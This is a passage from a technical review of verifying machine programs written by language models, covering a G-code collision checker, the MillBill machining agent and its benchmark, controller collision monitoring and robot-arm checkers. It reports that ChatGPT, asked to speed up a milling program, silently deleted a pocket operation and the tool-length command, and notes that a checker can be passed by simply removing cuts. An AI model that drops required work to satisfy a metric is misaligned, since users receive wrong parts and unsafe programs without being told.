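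The language model may also generate commands that the checker can't read. The checker in Lee's first paper accepts only variable assignments and the commands G00 and G01. If a program for GLLM's circle used G02, the command for an arc, it would have to be rewritten as many short straight moves before it could be checked.

### The message for line N045

The checker may find that the tool's swept volume overlaps the environment in thousands of voxels. Listing them would fill the prompt, so the software reports only the smallest box that contains them all.

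In Lee's example, line N045 is a G01 move to X50 Y50 Z-5. The message identifies this line and gives the box where the tool collides with the environment, which spans 45 to 55 in both X and Y and −10 to 0 in Z. It tells the model to rewrite the program between lines N040 and N050 so that the tool stays out of this box, and suggests raising the tool before moving sideways.

This suggestion cannot work here because the destination, X50 Y50 Z-5, is at the centre of the forbidden box, so every route to it ends in a collision. The model can only omit the cut, because making it would require a person to move the clamp. Lee's summary of the procedure gives different bounds for the same line, 30 to 40 in Y and 0 to 10 in Z. With those bounds, the obstacle lies beside the destination, and a 10 mm cutter could pass over it and come down on the other side. A better message would indicate whether the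 obstacle blocks the destination or only the route.

The box can also mislead because it surrounds only the overlap, which may be a small part of the obstacle. For example, if a bar clamp runs from Y0 to Y200 and a 10 mm cutter crosses it at Y50, the reported box runs from Y45 to Y55. If the model moves the cut to Y70, the cutter avoids the box but hits the same clamp. When a move crosses two clamps, a single box around both overlaps is too large because it includes the free space between them. The prompt lists the whole clamp, so a careful model could work out what happened, but then the message adds little beyond the line number.

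Fast moves into stock don't produce a usable message. The G00 rule rejects them, but Lee's formula for the conflict covers only overlaps with the environment, so it would return an empty set.

### Do located error messages help?

No one, including Lee, appears to have published a test of this loop. Lee writes that "comprehensive experimental validation remains an ongoing effort" and proposes a comparison with VERICUT, a commercial simulator. *MillBill* cites Lee's paper but does not test its method. *CNCGEN* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also gives a toolpath-writing model feedback on its cuts, but only during training, and the feedback comes from a second learned model that does not produce proofs.

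The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of tasks. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had two small models plan moves in 50 text-based games. A validator rejected any plan with an impossible command, and each model had four attempts per game. The share of games won depended on what the validator told the model:

| Feedback after a rejected plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
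|---|---|---|
| Plain error message | 28% | 16% |
| Location and rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus a list of possible commands | 72% | 58% |

The plain message already included the number of the failed command, so the second row doesn't show that locations are useless. The third row shows how much a model gains from being told what it could do instead. Lee's message contains a location, a forbidden region and a general hint, which is closer to the second row. The checker could give a more useful message with little extra work by testing the same move at greater heights. For a clamp that rises 8 mm above the stock, with 2 mm of padding, it could report that the move is clear with the tip above Z10.

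Experiments on repairing code have had mixed results. In tests of *VeriPilot* (2026), a debugging system for the chip-design language Verilog, telling the model the true location of a bug significantly improved its repairs. A correct reference design helped further, and stronger models gained more from both.

Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, found that rewriting only the suspicious lines of a faulty program worked less often than starting again. The study used 177 faulty programs in which tests pointed to particular lines. Models of 26 to 32 billion parameters replaced those lines in one set of attempts and, in another, wrote a new program without seeing the old one. Replacing the lines succeeded in 4.4% of attempts, and writing a new program succeeded in 10.1%. In almost half of the replacements, the model reproduced the lines that had been removed.

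Jha's result gives reason to doubt Lee's instruction to rewrite lines N040 to N050, but it isn't conclusive. The suspicious lines in Jha's work were estimated from test results, whereas a collision checker identifies exactly which move collides. Jha's models also didn't see an error message when they replaced the lines.

Even an exact line number may point to the wrong place, because the mistake may not be in the move that collides. The tool may hit a clamp at N045 because the model omitted the command to raise the tool at N030. In *LLM3* (2024), a planner for robots, feedback from motion-planning software raised the success rate and reduced the number of calls to the language model, but the model sometimes kept adjusting the action that had failed when it should have changed an earlier one.

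### Whether the loop ends

GLLM stops after a set number of rounds, but Lee's loop stops only when a proof succeeds, which may never happen. For example, if a clamp covers the spot where the part needs a hole, no program can both drill the hole and pass the check.

Lee argues that the model converges rapidly because the feedback penalises coordinates inside the forbidden box. But the feedback is only text in the prompt. It may make those coordinates less likely, but it doesn't prevent the model from writing them again or from avoiding one clamp with a path that hits another. Lee also assumes that the feedback contains no false positives, although the bounding box for fast moves produces them.

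Repeated attempts alone help little. In Jha's experiment, 4.4% of attempts succeeded, but only 6.8% of the programs were fixed within 16 attempts. About half would have been fixed if they had all been equally easy to repair, so the models had almost no chance of fixing most of them, however often they tried. Ray and Goyal found, in a subset of 15 games, that raising the limit from four attempts to eight led to no additional wins when the model received only the plain error.

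An endless loop is at least a safe failure, because no program reaches the machine. A practical version would stop after a few rounds and show the conflict to a person, who can move a clamp.

### "Correct by construction"

In software engineering, this phrase usually describes a method in which every step of writing a program preserves its correctness, so the result needs no separate check for the property in question. Some of *MillBill*'s toolpaths fit this description, because the software computes them from a surface already enlarged by the cutter's radius. "Checked after generation" would be a more accurate description of Lee's loop, because the model can write anything and the checker rejects what it cannot prove safe.

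A filter may reject every candidate program and leave the user with none, whereas a method that constructs correct programs produces one whenever it finishes.

### A program that passes may make the wrong part

Lee's loop accepts a program as soon as the checker proves that it avoids collisions. An empty program meets this condition because it never moves the tool. For line N045, the easiest repair is to delete the cut, and the program would then pass even though the part would lack whatever that line was supposed to make. GLLM's path comparison might detect the missing point, but Lee's stopping condition does not include that comparison. Lee leaves translating a user's intentions into logical specifications to future work.

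Language models have made this kind of omission on real jobs. For *CNC Milling Optimization via Intelligent Algorithms* (2026), two researchers at the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca asked ChatGPT to improve a milling program's surface finish and speed, and cut the part on a Haas machine. The time per part fell from 2.39 to 1.45 minutes and the surface became smoother, but ChatGPT had deleted the commands that milled a pocket, which made up 31% of the original code. A collision checker would not have flagged the deletion, because the shorter program moves the tool through less space.

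ChatGPT had also removed G43, the command that makes the controller allow for the length of the cutter. Without it, a cutter 80 mm long can run 80 mm too deep, and the researchers had to intervene manually to keep the tool from breaking. Lee's parser has no rule for G43 and always places the tool as if G43 were active, so it would compute the same swept volume with or without the command and could accept both programs.

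## MillBill, an agent that leaves the geometry to conventional software

ChatGPT was able to delete a pocket and a tool-length command because it could rewrite every line of the program. *MillBill*, published in November 2026, describes an agent whose language model never writes G-code. The model chooses operations, cutters and cutting data such as spindle speed. Conventional software then computes the toolpaths, writes the G-code and simulates the cut. The simulation checks the shape of the finished part precisely, but does not check for collisions with clamps or the tool holder.

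### Who decides what

MillBill starts from a CAD model of the part, the stock and the material. A neural network groups the part's faces into features such as holes and pockets, and ordinary geometry code measures them. The software then chooses which of six sides to machine from. Each chosen side is a separate setup with its own G-code program, and someone has to turn and reclamp the part between setups. For each setup, the software drafts a standard plan that gives every operation a cutter and cutting data.

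The language model, Qwen3.8-27B, revises this draft. It is a mid-sized open model that a company can run on its own computers, so confidential part designs can stay on site. It can reorder operations, pick other cutters, and adjust speeds and depths of cut. The software accepts only cutters from its library of 75, repairs sequences that break a hard rule (for example by finishing before roughing), and limits speeds and feeds to what the machine can do.

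After simulating the cut, the software corrects simple defects and reports the rest to the model, which can respond only with changes from a fixed list. In one example, the first build cut too deep on 7.5% of the surface. The model dropped the operation that removes sharp edges, and the second build did not cut too deep anywhere. The software makes at most three builds per setup and keeps the best.

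The model has some influence over the geometry. One change on the list is an operation's final depth, which is effectively a Z coordinate, and the software doesn't limit how far it may move from the original plan. The simulation shows the damage if the new depth takes the cutter into the part. But it doesn't include the machine table under the part, so it shows a perfect hole even when the drill goes much too far out of the bottom.

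### The swept-cutter test

The simulator keeps a list of all the cutter's moves. For any point in space, it can compute whether one of them removed the material there. Suppose the cutter's tip moves in a straight line and is at c(t) at time t, which runs from 0 to 1. Let R be the cutter's radius and d(t) the horizontal distance from the point p to the cutter's axis. The function η(d) gives the height of the cutting edge above the tip at distance d from the axis. The move removes p if, at some t,

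d(t) ≤ R and p_z ≥ c_z(t) + η(d(t))

The first condition puts the point within the cutter's radius, and the second puts it at or above the cutting edge.

For a flat end mill, which has a level bottom, η is zero. Let one of radius 5 move from (0,0,0) to (20,0,0). For the point (10,4,1), the first condition is

(20t − 10)² + 4² ≤ 5²

which holds for t between 0.35 and 0.65. The point is 1 mm above the tip, so the second condition holds too, and the cutter removes it. For (10,6,1), the left side is never less than 36, which is more than 25, so the point stays.

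A ball end mill has a rounded bottom, with η(d) = R − √(R² − d²). Its edge is 2 mm above the tip at 4 mm from the axis, so it would pass over (10,4,1) without removing that point. When a ball end mill moves at a slope, the simulator searches numerically for the lowest position of the edge above the point. The height has only one minimum along the move, so the search cannot settle on the wrong one. The simulator replaces arcs with short straight moves that deviate from the true curve by at most 0.01 mm.

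Unlike Lee's voxel model, this test needs no grid, but it checks only one point at a time, so *MillBill* samples 600,000 points on the surface of the intended part. Around each point, the simulator checks for material at 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1 mm outside the surface and at the same depths inside. If it finds material at all four outer positions, the part has excess material there. If material is missing at all four inner positions, the cutter has gouged the part. A surface that is 0.06 mm too high passes, because the two outermost positions are in air.

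A block of 200 by 100 by 50 mm has a surface of 70,000 square millimetres, so there are about nine sample points per square millimetre. That is ample for estimating how much of the surface is right, but a proof would also need a bound on what happens between the points, as it would with samples in time.

### Fast moves and gouges

Because fast moves cut material in the simulator, one that passes through the finished part leaves a groove and lowers the score.

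A fast move through material that the program was going to remove anyway doesn't change the finished shape, so checking that shape can't detect it. If someone deletes G01 from the slot program, the cutter crosses the block at top speed, but the simulated slot is still perfect. A separate safety check flags fast moves below the top of the stock, so it would catch this one, which runs at Z-3.

A rule based only on height can flag a harmless fast move across a pocket that is already empty, and it misses a fast move at Z5 into a clamp that rises 8 mm above the stock. The software can also keep a build that still has flags, because it ranks builds by number of safety issues, then by gouged area and overall score, and keeps the best one. The simulator assumes that fast moves follow a straight line, so it simulates the wrong path for a machine whose axes finish at different times.

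Another check looks for gouges while the software is still computing the toolpath. It uses a height map, a grid that stores the height of the intended surface in each cell. The check splits each move into short pieces and lifts, in steps of 0.01 mm, any piece that would cut into the part, so the language model doesn't have to repair anything. It does not cover arcs or toolpaths from FreeCAD, the open-source CAD program MillBill uses for jobs such as drilling and facing. Gouges in those paths show up only in the later simulation.

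### A reach test that the holder can fail

Before choosing the setups, the software tests which material each cutter could reach from each side. Write r_h for the holder's radius, r_t for the cutter's radius and L for the length of cutter that projects from the holder. A point at height z passes if

(highest part surface within r_h − r_t of the point, seen from above) − z ≤ L

The cutter can cut a point only if its axis comes within r_t of that point. Wherever the axis is within that distance, the holder covers at least a circle of radius r_h − r_t around the point. For a 40 mm diameter holder and a 10 mm diameter cutter, the circle's radius is 15 mm. If the part rises more than L above the point anywhere inside the circle, the holder would hit the part, so that cutter can't reach the point.

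A point that passes the test may still be out of reach, because the holder is wider than the circle. In a slot 36 mm wide and deeper than L, for example, the walls are 18 mm from the middle of the floor. They lie outside the 15 mm circle, so the test accepts the middle of the floor, but a holder 40 mm wide cannot enter the slot. *MillBill* acknowledges this limit and describes the test as only a necessary condition.

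The test also covers only the finished part and ignores stock that is still in the way. The software uses the test to choose setups and never checks the holder against the actual moves. In the simulation, the cutter has a shank of unlimited height and no holder, so the earlier example of a plunge that drives the holder into the block would show up as a clean hole.

### The benchmark

The benchmark consists of 100 parts from a collection of 4,294 CAD models on GrabCAD, a site where engineers share designs. The selection favours parts that a three-axis machine can make by excluding those where more than 0.5% of the material to be removed cannot be reached from any of the six sides. Ninety need more than one setup.

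For comparison, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B each worked as a code-writing agent. Each agent received the CAD files, the tool library and the 0.1 mm tolerance, and could write and run its own Python code to produce the G-code. The same simulator scored every program:

| System | Parts scored | Surface within 0.1 mm | Surface gouged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MillBill with Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 97.4% | 0.54% |
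| MillBill without a language model | 100 | 97.0% | 0.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra writing its own code | 99 | 94.3% | 1.50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 writing its own code | 100 | 83.0% | 4.76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B writing its own code | 82 | 7.9% | 38.99% |

On the parts it completed, Qwen3.8-27B on its own did worse than leaving the stock uncut, which would have put 10.6% of the surface within tolerance. The same model scored 97.4% inside MillBill, but it contributed little to that score, since the software reached 97.0% by carrying out its own standard plan (second row). The model improved 43 parts and made 23 worse. Its reduction in gouging came entirely from the ten parts that need only one setup.

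The comparison with the frontier models is less even than it looks in the table. Astra and Opus had a budget of $2 per part and at most 80 turns, and they received no feedback on their programs. MillBill could simulate a build with the same function that produced the final score, see its errors and try again. With only one build, it reached 95.6%, 1.3 points ahead of Astra. A second build raised the score to 97.2% and a third to 97.4%. But feedback alone does not explain the gap between strong and weak systems, because the Qwen agent received two rounds of it and still reached only 7.9%.

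The two leading systems also fail differently, which the averages don't show. In *MillBill*'s results for individual parts, Astra scored higher on 52 parts, MillBill scored higher on 42, and they tied on five. Astra reached 100.0% on 29 parts and MillBill on one. But Astra also scored below 90% on 18 parts, including one at 1.1%, while MillBill scored below 90% on five.

Results at other tolerances fit this pattern. At 0.05 mm, Astra was slightly ahead, with 90.2% against MillBill's 89.3%. At 0.5 mm, MillBill reached 98.1% and Astra 95.6%. Astra's programs were therefore very precise over most of the surface, but more than 4% of it was wrong by over half a millimetre.

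### Where the code-writing agents went wrong

The agents' errors were mainly in tool offsets and in the coordinate transformations for setups where the part is machined from its sides. For example, a part might be 100 mm long in X, 40 mm wide in Y and 30 mm high in Z, and need a hole in its right-hand end, centred at (100, 10, 5). To drill the hole, the operator stands the part on its left-hand end. One way of turning the part, with the zero point at a corner, moves each point (x, y, z) to (30 − z, y, x). The hole is then at X25 Y10, at a height of 100 mm. An agent that writes z instead of 30 − z would drill at X5, 20 mm from the right place, and the program would still run.

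Parts with a single setup need no such transformation. On the ten parts that MillBill machined from one side, Astra averaged 98.9% and MillBill averaged 95.4%. Ten parts are too few to be sure, but the results suggest that Astra's weakness is keeping track of several coordinate systems rather than planning the cuts. Coordinate mistakes can also cause a crash, since a drill positioned 20 mm from the correct place may hit the jaw of a vice.

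### Why a good score does not rule out a collision

The benchmark cannot detect that crash, because the simulator contains no vice. *MillBill* chooses setups by what the cutters can reach, without checking whether anyone could clamp the part that way. A full-depth pass around the outside of a part could run through the jaws that hold it and still score 100%. In terms of the earlier proof for fixed obstacles, the workspace model leaves out most of the obstacles. Lee's design does include fixtures and travel limits.

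Six of the 100 parts, for example, are too long for a typical three-axis machining centre. The longest, at 1,840 mm, is about three times the travel of such a machine's longest axis. MillBill's programs for these six parts averaged 98.8%, although a typical machine could not run them as written.

The swept-cutter test could find some of these collisions if the simulator also included the holder and the clamps. Take the earlier move from (0,0,0) to (20,0,0), with a holder of radius 20 whose lower end is 50 mm above the tip, and a clamp with a corner at (10,15,60). The cutter misses the corner by 10 mm. For the holder, the condition is

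(20t − 10)² + 15² ≤ 20²

which is true throughout the move, and the corner is above the holder's lower end, so the two collide. To cover a whole clamp, the software could place test points over its surface so that no part of the surface is more than 0.5 mm from a test point, and then enlarge the holder by 0.5 mm in every direction. If the enlarged holder contains none of the test points, the real one cannot touch the clamp's surface. Commercial simulators already include holders and fixtures, and MillBill leaves workholding to future work.

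### Should the model write coordinates?

Two years ago, there was little reason to let a language model handle the geometry itself. Šket, Potočnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for G-code generation in CNC machining*, asked two OpenAI models to write G-code for a 150 mm cube with five holes. In simulation, GPT-3.5's program drove the tool into the workpiece and left the top face unfinished, while GPT-4o's program worked. They also planted three errors in a correct program, including a fast move where a cutting move belonged. GPT-4o found all three, and GPT-3.5 reported none. Success on one simple part is weak evidence about harder work. The mechanical engineer Andy, in *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, gave models including Claude Opus 4.6 drawings of two lathe parts. No model produced a fully working plan for the harder part, and asking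 the models to review their own work didn't raise their scores.

Astra's results are far better than that, which weakens the claim that language models are unsuited to precise geometry. An agent that writes its own code can also do things that fixed software has no routine for. For example, MillBill skipped an operation for milling rounded edges because its software could not generate a toolpath for it.

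The better argument for MillBill's design is reliability. A programmer can fix a wrong transformation in conventional software once for every later part, whereas a language model may get the same transformation right on one part and wrong on the next. For a shop, 18 bad programs in 99 may matter more than 29 perfect ones, especially if nobody knows in advance which programs are bad. But the experiment doesn't show how many of the 18 Astra would have repaired with the feedback that MillBill received. It also doesn't test Astra inside MillBill, which might combine the strengths of both, and each system had only one run per part.

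In a third approach, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on about 50,000 synthetic machining jobs to predict toolpaths directly. On 800 real jobs, the network left about 18% of the material it should have removed. This figure isn't comparable with MillBill's because Zhou and colleagues measured volume on a 4 mm grid, which is too coarse to show errors of a tenth of a millimetre.

Software companies are adopting a division of labour like MillBill's. CIMdata's *ENCY Software launches the closed beta of AI Superagent* (2026) describes an agent that creates operations inside a machining program, runs that program's calculations and checks the simulation. Cimatron announced a three-axis toolpath agent for a trade show in September 2026.

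The choice of design affects where a collision checker gets its data. MillBill's software already holds the dimensions of each cutter and the position of the part in each setup, and a checker could read them directly. The code-writing agents had to supply their own description of the tools alongside the G-code. If an agent describes a cutter as longer than it is, a checker that relies on that description will place the holder too high and may accept a program that drives the holder into the part. The checker should therefore take tool dimensions from the shop's own library, whichever system wrote the program.

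## Industrial machine simulation and collision monitoring on the controller

MillBill's simulator does not model clamps or the tool holder. Commercial machine simulators model both, and manufacturers relied on these simulators long before language models wrote machine programs. On some machines, the controller also runs a simulation about a second ahead of the real machine and stops the machine before a collision. A formal checker would have to work alongside these tools or replace them.

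### Why simulators read the final G-code

Programmers usually plan a job in computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software, which stores the path as a list of cutter positions. Another program, the post-processor, then translates the list into G-code for a particular machine. Most CAM systems simulate the internal list. VERICUT, a simulator from the company CGTech, reads the translated G-code instead, as CGTech explains in Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *Is Independent G-Code Verification necessary?*

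The G-code can contain errors that the internal list does not. For example, a subroutine (a block of code that the main program calls) might switch the machine to incremental coordinates (G91) and not switch back. The machine then treats every coordinate as a distance from its current position. If the cutter's tip starts at the top surface, three passes at Z-3, Z-6 and Z-9 go 3, 9 and 18 mm deep instead of 3, 6 and 9. The last pass cuts through a 15 mm block into whatever is holding it. The internal list contains only the intended depths, so simulating it does not reveal the error.

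CGTech says internal data "will not show the true picture" for subroutines, multiple work offsets, tilted working planes and rotary axes. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but its argument applies to any checker. A language model that writes G-code directly produces no internal data, so only the G-code can be checked.

VERICUT follows that code by keeping its own copy of the controller's variables and updating them as the program runs. It can therefore handle branches and subroutines written for Siemens, Fanuc or Heidenhain controllers, which Lee's parser cannot read.

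A simulator also needs a record of which parts move together. On a mill whose table moves in X, the vice and the stock travel with the table, while the holder and cutter stay with the spindle. As the simulated axes move, the software tests pairs of bodies for contact and removes whatever stock the cutter passes through. CGTech calls the remaining solid the Cut Stock, and VERICUT uses it in its collision tests, so the holder may enter a pocket only after earlier moves have cleared it. VERICUT can also compare the Cut Stock with a model of the finished part, which would have revealed the pocket that ChatGPT deleted in Cluj-Napoca.

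CGTech says shops that use VERICUT fully can skip the cautious first run on the machine. *Real time collision avoidance on the CNC controller* (2016), from ModuleWorks, which supplies simulation software to CAM vendors and machine builders, gives reasons to doubt this. The simulator and the machine may interpret a command differently, or the operator may have fitted a tool of a different size. Operators also move the axes by hand and write short programs at the machine without simulating them. ModuleWorks has its own product to sell, but differences in interpretation occur. For example, Siemens' NX software shows rapid moves as straight lines, although many machines follow a bent path.

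### Checking a second ahead of the motion

To move the machine smoothly, a controller calculates axis positions in advance and stores them in a look-ahead buffer. According to *CNC-simulator*, Siemens' catalogue entry for ModuleWorks' Collision Avoidance System, a separate industrial PC reads these positions over a network and moves a digital model of the machine through them, simulating the removal of material. If the model shows a collision, the PC sends a stop signal before those positions reach the drives. Murtezaoglu (2025), in *Eliminating all CNC Machine Crashes by 2030?*, an article for ModuleWorks, writes that the model runs about one second ahead of the machine.

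The controller interprets the G-code before the monitor receives any positions, so those positions already reflect the bends in fast moves, the rounded corners and the stored work offset. A checker that works from the program's text has to make assumptions about all three.

The lead has to be long enough for the machine to stop. Let v be the speed, a the deceleration, and t the delay before the axes begin to slow down. The stopping distance is

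s = vt + v²/(2a)

A machine making a fast move at 30 m/min, or 500 mm/s, needs 500² / (2 × 5,000) = 25 mm to stop if it decelerates at a constant 5 m/s². If the drives take 0.05 s to build up that deceleration and another 0.05 s to release it, the machine needs 37.5 mm. If the obstacle is one second away, or 500 mm, and the machine must stop 5 mm short of it, the monitor has 457.5 mm of travel, or about 0.9 s, to find the collision and send the stop signal.

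A monitor that used only the current position would have much less room to stop an axis. To stop within 2 mm at the same deceleration, the axis could move no faster than 8.5 m/min, even with no delay. According to HEIDENHAIN's *TNC 640 User Manual* (2017), a common milling controller stops manual movements at a gap of 2 mm, and slows the axes beforehand so that they can stop in time. Beckhoff's *Axis collision monitoring* describes a simpler function that stops a pair of axes when the gap between their commanded positions falls below a minimum that allows for braking.

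### What the controller makers promise

HEIDENHAIN's *TNC 640 (34059x-05) ISO programming User Manual* (2015) explains that, while a program is running, the TNC 640 controller stops before any line that would bring two monitored objects within 5 mm of each other, and identifies both objects. Siemens offers a similar option on its own controller, described in *SINUMERIK ONE Monitoring and compensating* (2023). Simple solids or triangle meshes called protection areas enclose the parts of the machine, and the controller repeatedly calculates the clearance between them, but only for pairs that someone has listed.

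Siemens warns that the function "cannot guarantee complete protection against a collision" and leaves the operator responsible. The model may be inaccurate, and the controller cannot monitor a body that nobody has modelled. According to the manual, the controller also treats the protection areas on an axis as inactive until the axis has found its reference position. The signal that indicates active monitoring needs only one working pair, so it can be on while other pairs go unchecked.

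Modelling a fixture takes careful data entry. HEIDENHAIN's *TNC7 User's Manual Setup and Program Run* (2024) requires a closed mesh of at most 20,000 triangles and gives the example of a vice with its jaws 60 mm apart. If the operator opens the real vice wider, someone has to update the model. Even the manual's example has mismatched names. It defines jaws called "vise_jaw_1" and "vice_jaw_2", but its final parts list uses "vicse_jaw_1" and "vise_jaw_2".

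ModuleWorks had the same problem. Murtezaoglu writes that the system worked reliably only when it had the exact shapes of the tool, holder and clamps, which a CNC machine does not normally have. The company therefore published a free file format, MDES, that transfers this data from CAM software to the machine. Murtezaoglu also says the system avoids collisions without false alarms, but provides no test results. False alarms matter because an abrupt stop can mark the workpiece, and operators may switch off a monitor that stops the machine too often.

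ModuleWorks (2018) announced that the machine builder Chiron had adopted the system for its new machines under the name ProtectLine. *From On-Control Programming to Collision-Free Machining* (Johann, 2026), an October article on the two companies' work, describes adding programming to the same controls. Operators use a touchscreen, and the software helps them identify the part's features and choose operations. A camera monitors the working area before machining starts. The claims of shorter setups and fewer errors come from the vendors, but combining programming with collision monitoring on the control addresses a weakness, since programs written at the machine often bypass offline simulation.

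Even with monitoring, a program still needs to be checked before it runs. Monitoring finds a collision about a second before it would happen, when the part may be half cut. It also finds only the first collision, but a language model must be given all of them to repair the program. Monitoring also doesn't replace the certified safety functions that protect people.

### Can a simulation prove anything?

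Given the same program, machine model and settings, these simulators reach the same result every time. Lee, who says that simulation provides no proof, also calls it stochastic, which is the wrong word for these simulators. Random variation comes mainly from the controller, where other tasks on the computer may delay the monitor. ModuleWorks acknowledges such delays and relies on the look-ahead buffer to absorb them.

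A simulation that tests sampled positions can prove that a program is free of collisions only if the required clearance covers the movement between tests. At 500 mm/s, a monitor that tests a position every 2 ms leaves 1 mm of movement between tests. The cutter is then never more than 0.5 mm from a tested position, so 0.5 mm of clearance is enough and 5 mm is ample. Even a monitor that required no clearance would miss very little. For example, if a 10 mm cutter grazed a round pin 4 mm thick, the missed contact would be at most 0.02 mm deep. But if an offline simulator moves the cutter 20 mm between tests to save time, 5 mm of clearance does not rule out a collision between tests.

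The shapes in the model also contain errors. A mesh replaces curved surfaces with flat triangles, and if the corners lie on the surface of a round body, the flats lie inside it. On a holder 40 mm across, modelled with 24 sides, the middle of each flat is 0.17 mm inside the real surface. The model is therefore smaller than the real holder, so the check can miss a collision. A clearance of 5 mm easily covers both this error and the 0.5 mm from sampling, but somebody has to add up the errors to confirm this.

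A deterministic simulator could therefore support a proof. Lee is right that these products lack a stated soundness theorem, which would give the step size, shape tolerances and assumptions under which a clean result rules out contact. But Lee's parser can miss voxels that the tool enters, so a theorem about the parser's sets of voxels would not guarantee more in practice than the commercial simulators do. A shop that has to choose now is better off with a commercial simulator, because it includes the tool holder and reads complete programs.

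### Running generated robot code in the vendor's simulator

The robot maker ABB also offers a simulator, RobotStudio, which includes a virtual controller that runs programs in RAPID, ABB's robot language. In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind CNCGEN, connected a language model to RobotStudio. The model writes a program using passages from ABB's manual and 106 working examples from a vehicle maker. After checks on the program's structure and content, the software runs it on the virtual controller and returns error messages, joint angles, signals and the positions of objects.

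In one task, a suction gripper placed boxes on a pallet. The program released each 100 mm box with the tool's reference point 40 mm above the top of the box. When the workflow reused the same release height for boxes 200 mm tall, the reference point was 60 mm below the top, inside the box. The code was valid and the arm could reach every target, but the gripper failed to release the box. Raising the offset from 40 to 140 mm fixed the problem.

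Another task was to stack 14 boxes in a pyramid. The first program worked with shorter boxes. With taller boxes on a different pallet, two attempts failed because some targets were out of reach, and a third placed six boxes before a wrist joint went out of range. The final program placed all 14 and moved the arm through a neutral pose before returning it to its home position. Checking only the program text would have missed these faults, because they depend on the dimensions of the arm, the boxes and the cell.

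This loop is not a collision checker, however, because its main signals do not include a test for overlapping bodies. A program that swung the arm through a shelf and still stacked the boxes could pass. The gripper's reference point was well inside the box, and the workflow detected the error only because the box didn't come off. The work also covers only one simulated cell, which people had set up beforehand.

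A program that works in simulation may still fail on the robot. Li and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure how often this happens. One system in their survey, ReSkill, succeeded in 72 of 80 trials in simulation and 62 of 80 on the real robot.

### A trial with working engineers

Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, tested a coding agent at AKE Technologies, which programs ABB robots. Four engineers with at least seven years of experience worked on six types of task on two days, eight weeks apart, though one engineer missed the second day. They finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. The team lead, who knew which solutions were agent-assisted, also rated those lower on average for functionality.

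The engineers normally check a robot's movements by watching them in RobotStudio, but the agent had access only to the code. Nobody who used the agent was able to reverse a path or program the robot to stack batteries within the time limit. Three of the agent's four successes were on the repetitive task of writing movement routines between given positions.

Fares and Herbold suggest giving the agent access to RobotStudio. That might help, but it probably wouldn't solve every problem, because the agent also did badly at copying routines and renaming variables, tasks that require little spatial understanding. Their earlier study, *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025), found that an open model could make small changes like these from a prompt alone. In the later trial, the engineers asked the agent to make every change, even adding a comma. The agent kept rewriting large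 parts of the code and departed from versions that had been correct.

The choice of model probably mattered too. AKE doesn't allow customers' data to leave the company, so the agent used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model that runs on a single local graphics processor. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger, so this trial is weak evidence about them. But other companies with confidential data face the same restriction.

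### How far AI programming has reached shops

*SemaPLC* (2026) reports a more favourable result with an agent for programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that switch motors, valves and conveyors. According to the company's own project reports, engineers on several internal projects needed 45% less development time on average. However, code for these controllers usually contains few of the coordinates that cause collisions.

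In metal cutting, AI-assisted programming had reached commercial products by 2026, but reliable counts of the shops using it are hard to find. Modern Machine Shop's *ModuleWorks, Siemens Partnership Adds Collision Avoidance to CNCs* mentions early users of CAM Assist, an AI tool that reduces repetitive programming work. The trade press is enthusiastic, and Brooks (2026) writes in *The Future of Machining* that generative and agentic AI are becoming foundational to the next generation of machining expertise.

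Vendors are also promoting simulation alongside programming. In September 2026, Siemens launched an initiative that links programming, simulation and the machine. Automation World's *Siemens Launches ‘Meet at the Machine’ Initiative To Accelerate Machine Tool Productivity* (2026) repeats the claim that it could halve the time needed to start production. In *Why Are Manufacturers Moving Machining Validation Upstream?*, an article from the software company Hexagon, Thenoz (2026) argues that simulating jobs before production makes shops less dependent on individual skill.

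The new agents from ENCY and Cimatron work inside CAM software, so shops can check the programs with the simulation tools they already use. A shop that lets a language model write G-code directly has to add a simulator and give it models of the machine, the holders and the clamps.

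## RoboCritics and VeBot, two checkers for generated robot-arm programs

Zhou and colleagues' workflow used ABB's simulator to run generated robot code, but did not check whether the arm collided with anything. Two systems from 2026 do check for collisions. RoboCritics simulates the whole program and inspects the motion before the real arm moves. VeBot checks a program piece by piece while the robot carries it out, because a household robot rarely starts with a complete map.

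### How RoboCritics inspects a motion

RoboCritics starts from a file that lists the position, size and orientation of every object in the scene. GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, receives this information with the user's request and writes a program from ready-made commands. A solver then computes the motion of a UR3e robot arm from Universal Robots as a list of states. Each state contains a time, the joint angles, the position of every link (a rigid segment of the arm) and the distances between pairs of links.

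Five hand-written functions, which Kim and colleagues call critics, go through this list. Each returns OK, Warning or Error, with an explanation and a hint. The pinch-point critic checks the distances between links, because a hand can get caught between two links as they close. It returns an Error if a distance is below one threshold and a Warning if it is below a larger one. The collision critic measures the distance between the gripper and each object. A third critic measures how much of the workspace the arm uses, and a fourth flags fast motion in the direction of the gripper's fingers.

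The joint-speed critic takes a reference point on each link and divides the distance it moves between two states by the time between them. If the point moves 60 mm in 0.05 s, its speed is 1.2 m/s, above the recommended 1 m/s, so the critic issues a Warning. This method can underestimate the danger. Suppose the gripper holds a rod that sticks out 300 mm from the wrist's axis, and the wrist turns at 180 degrees per second. The tip moves at about 0.94 m/s, while a reference point on the axis does not move.

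The critics come from *CoFrame*, an earlier training program for people who work with collaborative robots, which share a space with humans. Schoen, White and colleagues based its rules on interviews with engineers, implementers and trainers. One of them said that a robot moving steak knives is no longer collaborative, so CoFrame considers what the robot carries. None of the five critics in RoboCritics considers this, so they return the same results for a knife as for an apple on the same path.

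### Boxes around the gripper

The collision critic encloses the gripper and each object in boxes whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. This makes the distance easy to compute. In two dimensions, the gap between boxes A and B along the X axis is

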